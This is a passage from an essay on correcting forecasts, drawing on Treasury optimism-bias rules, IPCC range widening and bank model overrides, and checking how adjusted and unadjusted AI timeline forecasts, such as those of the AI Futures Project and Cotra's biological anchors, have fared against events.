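The Treasury also divides the 39% among its causes. Poor contractors account for 5% of it, complex design for 2%, an inadequate business case for 22%, poor information about the project for 5% and the site for 3%, with the rest spread over other causes. In the example, the planners have fully dealt with all of these except the business case, which they have dealt with only 40%. The correction shrinks to match:

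5% + 2% + (0.4 × 22%) + 5% + 3% = 23.8%

39% × (1 − 0.238) = 29.7%

28 × 1.297 = 36.3 months

By the time the client signs the contract, good management should ideally have reduced the correction to 2%, which gives 28.6 months. The Treasury lets planners reduce it only if they have clear evidence that they have dealt with each cause, and someone independent should verify that evidence. *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018) explains that a reduction without objective evidence can let the original optimism back in.

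The estimate also has to include any money spent on removing a risk. In HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026), a £100 million engineering project starts with a 66% correction, or £66 million. The planners then spend £10 million on a measure that prevents a £30 million risk. The correction falls to £36 million, the base cost rises to £110 million, and the total falls from £166 million to £146 million.

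The evidence that such corrections work is fairly good. In Britain, average cost overruns on major projects fell from 38% to 5% after planners adopted reference class forecasting, although the government may also have improved project management in other ways over the same period. *Practical application and empirical evaluation of reference class forecasting for project management* compares the method with common alternatives, including Monte Carlo simulation, on data from real projects and finds that it forecast both cost and time most accurately. Themsen (2019), in *The processes of public megaproject cost estimation*, disputes its accuracy for very large public projects.

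Choosing the comparison group takes judgment too. Servranckx, Vanhoucke and Aouam (2021) tested the method on 52 real projects and found that its accuracy depended on which features they used to define similarity. Requiring more shared features makes the past projects more relevant but leaves fewer of them. AI timelines are an extreme case of this trade-off because nobody has automated AI research before.

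### Rules for errors that nobody has measured

Climate scientists have to allow for errors in their models decades before they can check the result. In its 2013 report, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, took the range that contained 90% of the models' warming projections and called it only "likely", which it defines as a probability of at least 66%. For a high-emissions future, that range was 2.6 to 4.8°C by the end of the century. The models share assumptions and leave out some processes, so the range of their projections understates the uncertainty.

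If "likely" means exactly 66% and the errors follow a bell curve, the rule makes the distribution about 1.7 times as wide:

1.645 / 0.954 = 1.72

The numbers on the left are how many standard deviations on either side of the middle cover 90% and 66% of a bell curve. The chances of warming above 4.8°C and below 2.6°C each rise from 5% to 17%, and the central estimate stays the same.

The IPCC's widening rule would turn a timeline model's 70% into 62% and its 90% into 77%. In August 2026 Halstead made cuts of about that size, from 70% to 60% and from "nearly 90%" to 80%. But the rule would also have raised a 10% chance of very early arrival to 23% and left the median unchanged. Halstead's two published cuts don't show whether the chances of early arrival also changed.

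The IPCC's 66% figure is a fudge factor in the sense that it has no exact derivation. But the IPCC applied one published rule to a whole set of projections, so it couldn't easily vary the figure to suit a preferred answer. Nobody can yet score it against end-of-century outcomes. In 2021 the IPCC replaced it for global temperature with a method that combined the models with observed warming and a separate assessment of how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide. Lifland and colleagues did something similar when they kept only the model runs that matched METR's estimate.

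Bank regulators have concentrated on how banks manage adjustments after making them. Banks use models to predict loan losses, and staff override the predictions when they seem wrong. During the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, output collapsed while government support kept many borrowers paying, a combination missing from the data used to build the models. Rules published in 2023 by the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority require banks to document such adjustments, have the important ones independently reviewed, and plan how to fix the model so that the adjustment can end.

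In 2011, American regulators told banks to track how well overrides performed. They warned that frequent overrides, or overrides that consistently improve the results, often mean that the model needs rebuilding. They also warned banks against adding "conservative" adjustments freely, because their effect in a complex model may not be obvious. This guidance describes good practice but gives no evidence that adjusted figures are more accurate.

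Lifland's adjustments to the AI Futures Model would partly satisfy a bank regulator, because he documented his reasons and readers outside the group have challenged them. But a bank would also have had to plan how to add data bottlenecks to the model, so that it would no longer have to adjust for them each time.

### Which lessons carry over to AI timelines

Sales planners make thousands of forecasts and learn the results within weeks. If timeline adjustments helped 62% of the time, as those of McNees's economists did, it would take about 130 independent results to distinguish them reliably from chance. The AI Futures Project has published only a handful of adjustments, and several concern the same milestone. Fildes and colleagues calculated the best weight to give the adjustments made by each company's staff, but nobody can do this for Lifland's.

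Taking the weight from another field wouldn't work either. McNees's finding that forecasters adjust too much comes from four economists in the 1980s, and halving every adjustment improved forecasts adjusted in one direction but worsened those adjusted in the other, at the same companies. Accuracy can also change over time, as McNees found with a statistical model whose forecasts of business investment were the most accurate in the early 1980s, by a sizeable margin, and the least accurate in the late 1980s. AI companies have changed faster than the American economy did in that decade.

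The finding that downward adjustments work better is not a reason to favour later dates for AI, even though both involve expecting less. The planners' upward adjustments failed because their colleagues were enthusiastic about their own promotions. A timeline forecaster might be pulled towards early dates by friends at AI companies, or towards late dates by fear of looking foolish, and the sales data can't show which pull is stronger. Forecasters could still copy the method by scoring their upward and downward adjustments separately.

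The Treasury's percentages don't transfer directly either. For equipment and development projects, which include software and "leading edge" work, the Treasury starts by adding 54% to the planned time. In December 2025 Lifland's model implied a wait of just under five years for Automated Coder. Adding 54% would give mid-2033, a year later than the date he chose. The 54% measures how far projects overran their managers' plans, whereas a timeline model that extrapolates METR's measurements already includes past delays, so it doesn't need the same correction. The percentage would be much better suited to a company's own announcement of when it will finish an automated researcher.

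For timeline models, the closest equivalent to a record of overruns is the history of their corrections. In 2025 the AI Futures Project's corrections made its forecast dates later, and in 2026 they made them earlier. This record is too short to support a percentage adjustment. Because the errors went in both directions, it supports widening the range, as the IPCC did, more than adding a fixed delay.

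The value of newer information does carry over to AI timelines, because it doesn't depend on having thousands of results. A model's inputs can be months old, and AI capabilities change noticeably in that time. The economists' interest-rate adjustments worked because anyone could look up the current rate. A forecaster who knows of a new AI measurement likewise has a good reason to depart from the model. It is usually best to add the measurement to the model and run it again, but an adjustment is a reasonable stopgap if that takes too long.

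The benefit of averaging carries over to AI timelines only if the forecasts are independent. Kokotajlo and Lifland have spent months building and testing their model, so their intuitions and its output probably share many errors, and averaging the two would mostly shrink the adjustment. It would be better to average the model's output with a date that a forecaster wrote down before seeing the model, such as Lifland's mid-2024 median of 2035 for artificial general intelligence, or with a date from someone who has never used it. Such a date can also be badly wrong, so the case for giving it half the weight is much weaker than it was for managers who knew their products.

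Written reasons for adjustments are useful even when results are years away, and AI forecasters record theirs better than the companies Fildes and Goodwin studied. They report that 69% of the firms they surveyed claimed to record why they adjusted forecasts, but none of the four they observed did so effectively. Three of the four had software with a place for notes, but staff couldn't use those notes to explain past adjustments. The AI Futures Project's published supplements let outsiders check which reasons it repeated and which it dropped.

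However, keeping records of adjustments doesn't by itself improve them. Fildes and colleagues describe an experiment by Lim and O'Connor in which people kept making harmful adjustments even as a display showed them that the changes were reducing accuracy and costing them money. AI forecasters will have to wait much longer than those participants did for equally clear feedback.

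## How adjusted and unadjusted AI forecasts have fared

None of the milestones in recent timeline models has been reached, so nobody can yet check whether adjusting a model's arrival date made it more accurate. Many shorter-range forecasts of AI progress can already be checked, and most of those about benchmarks and revenue were too low, partly because forecasters doubted that a recent speed-up would last. The evidence on arrival dates is much weaker because it only compares old forecasts with newer ones.

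### Forecasts that have come due

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament came closest to a fair comparison of judgment with an unadjusted model. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares participants' answers to 38 questions with the outcomes and with a formula that extended the current trend. Individual superforecasters and domain experts failed to beat the formula. The median of all their forecasts was much more accurate, but it also showed no sign of beating the formula. Some questions were easy to forecast by formula because they concerned rare events that never happened or quantities that change slowly. The questions covered climate and weapons as well as AI.

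The errors on the AI questions were all in the same direction. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what AI later achieved.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

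The same forecasters were too optimistic about green technology. The superforecasters' median forecast was that 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide would be captured directly from the air in 2024, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Applying a general rule that technology takes longer than people expect would have improved their climate forecasts and worsened their AI forecasts.

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compared more recent forecasts, including his own, with 18 months of progress. Todd writes about AI and belongs to the Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public.

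| Measure | Typical forecast | His own forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Lower than his | 32% by end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Lower than his | 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success | 3 hours by end of 2026 | 6 hours by end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
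| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by end of 2025 | 12% by 2027 | 5.7% at end of 2025 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by end of 2026 (superforecasters) | None given | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Three of his formal forecasts fell within the ranges he had stated, and the two that missed both predicted much slower progress than occurred. His median forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may have been too high. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, AI experts had underestimated it somewhat less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic.

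Mathematics produced the largest errors. In December 2024, more than a thousand published AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an open problem such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd had put the chance of a Millennium Prize solution by December 2027 at 7%. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median LEAP expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2040. Assuming the same chance every year, that implies only about 7% by September 2026.

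Other surveys did better. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median respondent expected a FrontierMath score of 40% at the end of 2025, and the outcome was 40.7%. Respondents were also about right on RE-Bench, but 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skill. They predicted 88% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, but the actual score was 81%. An analyst at Open Philanthropy found that participants in an older forecasting tournament with cash prizes had underestimated benchmark progress but overestimated growth in computing power and, to a lesser extent, economic measures. Todd and most other forecasters were right that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Adjusting every AI forecast by the same percentage would therefore have made some of them worse.

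### Halfway back to the old trend

Todd attributes many of his errors to discounting the faster progress seen since 2024. In early 2025 it was unclear whether that pace would continue or fall back to the earlier rate, so he often forecast halfway between the two, but the faster pace continued.

In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt estimated in August 2025 that METR's time horizon had been doubling about every 135 days that year, against 210 days historically. Over the next 500 days, the faster rate gives 3.7 doublings, or 13-fold growth, and the slower rate gives 2.4 doublings, or fivefold growth. A forecast that discounts the faster trend to halfway between the two gives three doublings, or eightfold growth. If the faster trend holds, AI will reach that level about three months earlier than forecast.

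That mistake is fairly small, and reasonable for somebody who thinks the two trends are equally likely, but it can't explain how AI came close to Todd's 2030 score on FrontierMath more than three years early. Todd names two other causes. He gave too little weight to further acceleration, and he read the benchmark scores on the wrong scale. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is the same size as a rise from 10% to 20%, not from 10% to 12%. He says his forecasts improved once he corrected for the scale and stopped expecting the old trend to return.

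An upward adjustment can also be too small. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a forecast Cotra made in January 2026 for METR's 50% time horizon at the end of the year. The trend since 2019 implied a little under 20 hours, and she raised this to 24 because the recent trend might be faster. In March METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, up from five for a model released only two and a half months earlier, and she already considered her forecast much too conservative. METR's estimate was very uncertain, with a range of 5.3 to 66 hours. If the year-end figure is above 22 hours, her forecast will have been closer than the older trend's, even if her adjustment was far too small.

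### What the LEAP panel expected

LEAP's panelists answered between 20 April and 11 May 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The longest 80% time horizon was then 1.5 hours, and the median forecasts for the end of the year were 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Mythos Preview. That exceeded the public's forecast and came close to the other two with more than seven months left in the year. Todd's summary slightly overstates the result in saying that AI had already reached what most people expected, but the panel's forecasts left very little room for further progress that year.

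These forecasts looked less than nine months ahead. Extrapolating from 1.5 hours with METR's long-run doubling time of 196 days gives 3.7 hours by the end of December. Its more recent doubling time of 131 days gives 5.8 hours, close to Todd's forecast of 6. The panel's medians were below both extrapolations.

The panel also forecast when an AI would reach an 80% horizon of eight hours. The median answer was 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public. Extended from METR's May figure, the recent trend reaches eight hours in November 2026 and the long-run trend does so around the end of January 2027. The experts' median is about three years later than the long-run trend implies. The outcome would be a good test of such a large discount to the trend, if METR can still measure horizons that long.

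The superforecasters, who had been most surprised by AI progress in the 2022 tournament, now forecast an earlier date than the experts did for AI completing eight-hour tasks. Since the previous summer, they had also raised their estimate of AI's impact by 2040 about twice as much as the experts had.

LEAP's longer-range forecasts are harder to score. LEAP asks when more than half of its panelists will agree that artificial general intelligence exists, and the experts' median answer is 2050. These answers are partly forecasts of other people's opinions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* needed a correction because it had misdescribed the answers to another question of this kind.

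### When company leaders say six months

Todd's finding about company leaders also amounts to a discount. He writes that a reader would "have done pretty well" by assuming that what the leaders promised in six months would take six to 18 months. In the slowing formula, that is a speed ratio of one-third to 1.

It isn't clear how to apply this to longer forecasts. An event that leaders expect in two years will take two to six years if they underestimate waits by a factor of one to three, but only two to three years if they run up to a year late. Both rules give the same range for six-month promises, so results from those promises can't show which rule is right. Todd also worked out the range after seeing the results, and outcomes can easily fall within a threefold range, so it needs testing on new promises.

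Anthropic has forecast extremely capable AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* proposes treating this forecast as clearly wrong if AI systems obviously can't do things like fully or almost fully automate AI research by the start of July 2027. That outcome would count against Anthropic's forecast, but not against a reader who had already adjusted it to a later date.

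### Measuring the pace of *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project has derived a correction from data by comparing its 2025 scenario with events. In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo put real progress at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. The individual measures varied widely:

- On SWE-bench Verified, the scenario had scores rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best actual score was 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain.
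- OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion four months late.
- METR's 80% time horizon was moving at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the April 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve that the group had originally published, which contained an error.

The last comparison shows how much the standard of comparison matters, since someone using the faulty curve would have concluded that forecasts needed a discount of a third, while someone using the model itself would have seen no need for one.

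By August the AI Futures Project had raised its estimate to 70–90%. Part of the rise came from new data, but the group had also dropped some older predictions from the comparison, including the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, so the rise does not cleanly measure acceleration between February and August. The estimate is still a better basis for a discount than a general feeling that scenarios run late, because readers can see which predictions it uses and recalculate it without the ones they distrust.

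Using the ratio to forecast takes further judgment. At the measured 65% of the scenario's pace, the takeoff from full coding automation to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. But Lifland and Kokotajlo expected computing power and staff to grow more slowly in future, and when they used their model to account for this, the period became mid-2028 to mid-2030.

The ratio can also be used as a rough check on the discounts from April 2025. According to FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update*, the scenario has a leading company widely deploying superhuman coders in March 2027, 23 months after publication. Lifland's date of 2030 was about 63 months after publication, which requires progress to average 37% of the scenario's pace. FutureSearch's date of 2032 requires 26%. Progress up to August 2026 was much faster than either. Both forecasts could still come true if progress slows sharply,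 which a shortage of data or computing power might cause. But the slowdown would now have to be more severe to make up for the fast start.

### Forecasts judged against later beliefs

Lifland's April 2025 discount moved his forecast for a superhuman coder from December 2028 to 2030. He later approved of the discount, basing his judgment on a newer model rather than an event, and repeated that approval in August 2026. His approval shows how unreliable it can be to check an adjustment against later beliefs.

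Less than three months later, Lifland and colleagues forecast a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. That milestone requires research skill as well as coding, so if they are right, superhuman coders should arrive at about the same time or earlier. If superhuman coders arrive at the end of 2027, Lifland's model will have been a year too late and his adjusted date two and a half years too late, so the adjustment that seemed wise in August will have more than doubled the error. The time-horizon model's date of August 2027, which he had discounted the most, will have been the closest of his dates.

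The November forecast is not an outcome either, and if superhuman coders arrive after September 2029, Lifland's discount will have helped after all.

An earlier adjustment by Lifland has fared worse. In 2021 his median for transformative AI was about 2060, and he was generally allowing for a bias towards short timelines among people interested in AI and AI safety. People who expect powerful AI soon do have more reason to enter the field, but that doesn't show that their timelines are wrong. Lifland also didn't record how many years he had added.

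In July 2022 Lifland moved his median to about 2050, writing that he and other forecasters had "badly underestimated" progress on MATH and MMLU. He made that change in response to actual results, whereas he later felt reassured about 2030 because of a model. According to the AI Futures Project, his median was 2038 by January 2024 and 2035 by the middle of that year. Kokotajlo, one of the people such an allowance would have applied to, had a median of 2029 in August 2021. Neither man's date has arrived, but Lifland has since moved almost all the way to Kokotajlo's.

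In *AI 2027*'s timelines research, FutureSearch's forecasters gave the latest median date for superhuman coders, 2032, because they expected research bottlenecks, commercial distractions and government intervention to slow progress. Six months later, FutureSearch considered events so far to be light evidence for its original view. Over the rest of 2025 the other forecasters moved towards that view, with Lifland reaching about 2032 and Kokotajlo late 2029. In April 2026 both moved their dates about a year and a half earlier, and FutureSearch moved its own to 2031, so the 2025 shift did not provide lasting support for FutureSearch's original view.

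### A wrong input in biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model gave a median of 2052, which Scott Alexander no longer finds plausible. His *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* uses a 2025 report card by John Crox to find the mistake. Cotra was close on how fast spending would grow and chip prices would fall, but badly wrong about algorithms. She expected them to make training about 30% more efficient each year, but the actual rate was about 200%, meaning efficiency tripled every year.

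Two errors produced that figure. Cotra's main source, the study of image recognition, implied gains of about 70% a year. She then assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because the researchers in the study had been working directly on a narrow, well-defined test and transformative AI would have no such target. Later research suggested that she should have assumed faster progress instead, because the image test was an easy task, and algorithms improve more slowly on easy tasks, where researchers have already found the simplest gains.

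The table shows how each error affects the time needed for a trillionfold increase in effective computation, roughly the gap that Alexander describes. Each estimate combines a rate of algorithmic progress with the growth in computing power that Cotra assumed.

| Yearly gain from algorithms | Yearly growth in effective computation | Years for a trillionfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times, Cotra's adjusted figure | 3.6 times | 21.6 |
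| 1.7 times, from the image study | 4.7 times | 18.0 |
| 3 times, from later data | 8.3 times | 13.1 |

Without the haircut, the wait would have been about three and a half years shorter, and a better measurement would have shortened it by another five. The table uses constant growth rates, whereas Cotra's spending growth slowed over time, so it understates the delay in her full model. The proportions still suggest that the unrepresentative study added more to the delay than her judgment about it did. The explicit 10% chance that none of the anchors was right mattered less than either, since removing it raises the probability for 2050 by only five percentage points.

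Crox also put current estimates from Epoch AI into Davidson's later version of the model, which then gave 2030. This result supports correcting a model's inputs before discounting its output. A forecaster who thought the 2020 model might be wrong and moved its date later "to be safe" would have increased the error, because the date was already too late.

A reader of Astral Codex Ten, the blog that published the retrospective, disputed that one input explains the miss. The reader pointed out that Cotra listed about five changes when she shortened her own timelines in 2022, and none was simply faster algorithmic progress. Other reasonable choices in 2020 could therefore also have given an earlier date. The reader couldn't show that social pressure had influenced Cotra's original choices, and conceded that such a claim is very hard to test.

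### How far the record can be trusted

All of the recent scores come from one period in which AI progress sped up. Anybody who discounts a trend will look foolish if it continues and wise if it breaks, so a few years of acceleration can't tell us how often such discounts help. The forecasts also overlap. A single advance in training can raise scores in mathematics and programming together, and then revenue. If n forecasts have errors with an average correlation of r, they carry about as much information about the typical error as this many independent forecasts:

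n / [1 + (n − 1)r]

Twenty forecasts with a pairwise correlation of 0.5 carry about as much information as 1.9 independent ones. Very few people have published forecasts from both before and after adjustment, and most of the examples are Lifland's.

Discounts may also improve forecasts of real work more than forecasts of benchmark scores. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolated METR horizons with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. At 80% success, the extrapolations are 33 times as long as the horizon inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one inside Google. The OpenAI gap is about five doublings, or 22 months at METR's recent rate. Naam also finds that this gap widened between June and October 2026, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolations. Forecasters who discounted benchmark scores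 were mostly wrong, but those who expected high scores to translate slowly into real work may still be right. Many of the discounts on Automated Coder partly reflect that expectation.

Tadepalli thinks people updated too quickly in November and calls their updates "suspiciously asymmetric". Some reported feeling physically ill when METR's report on Anthropic came out, but Tadepalli thinks evidence pointing the other way also deserved a response. Google DeepMind's public models had caught up with its rivals', even though its results on automating research looked more like OpenAI's than like METR's picture of Anthropic. If help from AI now determined who leads, a company with weaker internal models should have fallen further behind. OpenAI's survey of its researchers also implied that AI was speeding up overall progress by only 10–12%, though Tadepalli expects the true figure to be somewhat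 higher.

The AI Futures Project moved its dates later through much of 2025 and earlier in 2026, so its record doesn't show a bias in direction. Lifland's median for artificial general intelligence moved four years later between April and November 2025, over several steps. In November 2026, Kokotajlo's median for a Superhuman AI Researcher was at least a year earlier than it had been less than three months before, and the group named one report as the biggest single reason for its new forecasts. Strong evidence can justify a jump like this. Readers could check whether the group is even-handed by seeing how much later it moves its dates if another company's data imply a much smaller speed-up.

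Discounts for laws and politics have a different record from technical ones. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) reviewed Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, and found that the technical forecasts had held up while the political and cultural ones mostly hadn't. Kokotajlo correctly predicted chatbots that write notes to themselves while reasoning, followed by agents. He also expected a large surge in AI propaganda, an internet divided into ideological camps and AI that changes people's political views. He has since said he was largely wrong about the propaganda and probably wrong about the persuasion. *AI 2027* also wrongly predicted that China would centralise its AI companies by mid-2026, but DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete.

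A forecaster's success in predicting benchmarks gives little reason to trust their 30% discount for regulation, because no trend line shows when a government will act. Nardo's examples are all dramatic changes that didn't happen as predicted, which might suggest making policy discounts smaller, but there are only a handful of them and none involves a limit on training AI.

In a contrary example, FutureSearch had expected government friction to delay superhuman coders. *AI 2027* had imagined such friction, with officials treating concern about AI safety as disloyalty. In February 2026, the US defense secretary designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused some of the Pentagon's terms, though a judge later blocked the designation. AI progress continued at least as fast as before. FutureSearch still considered the friction real, but doubted that it would slow development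 as much as it had assumed, and moved its forecast a year earlier.
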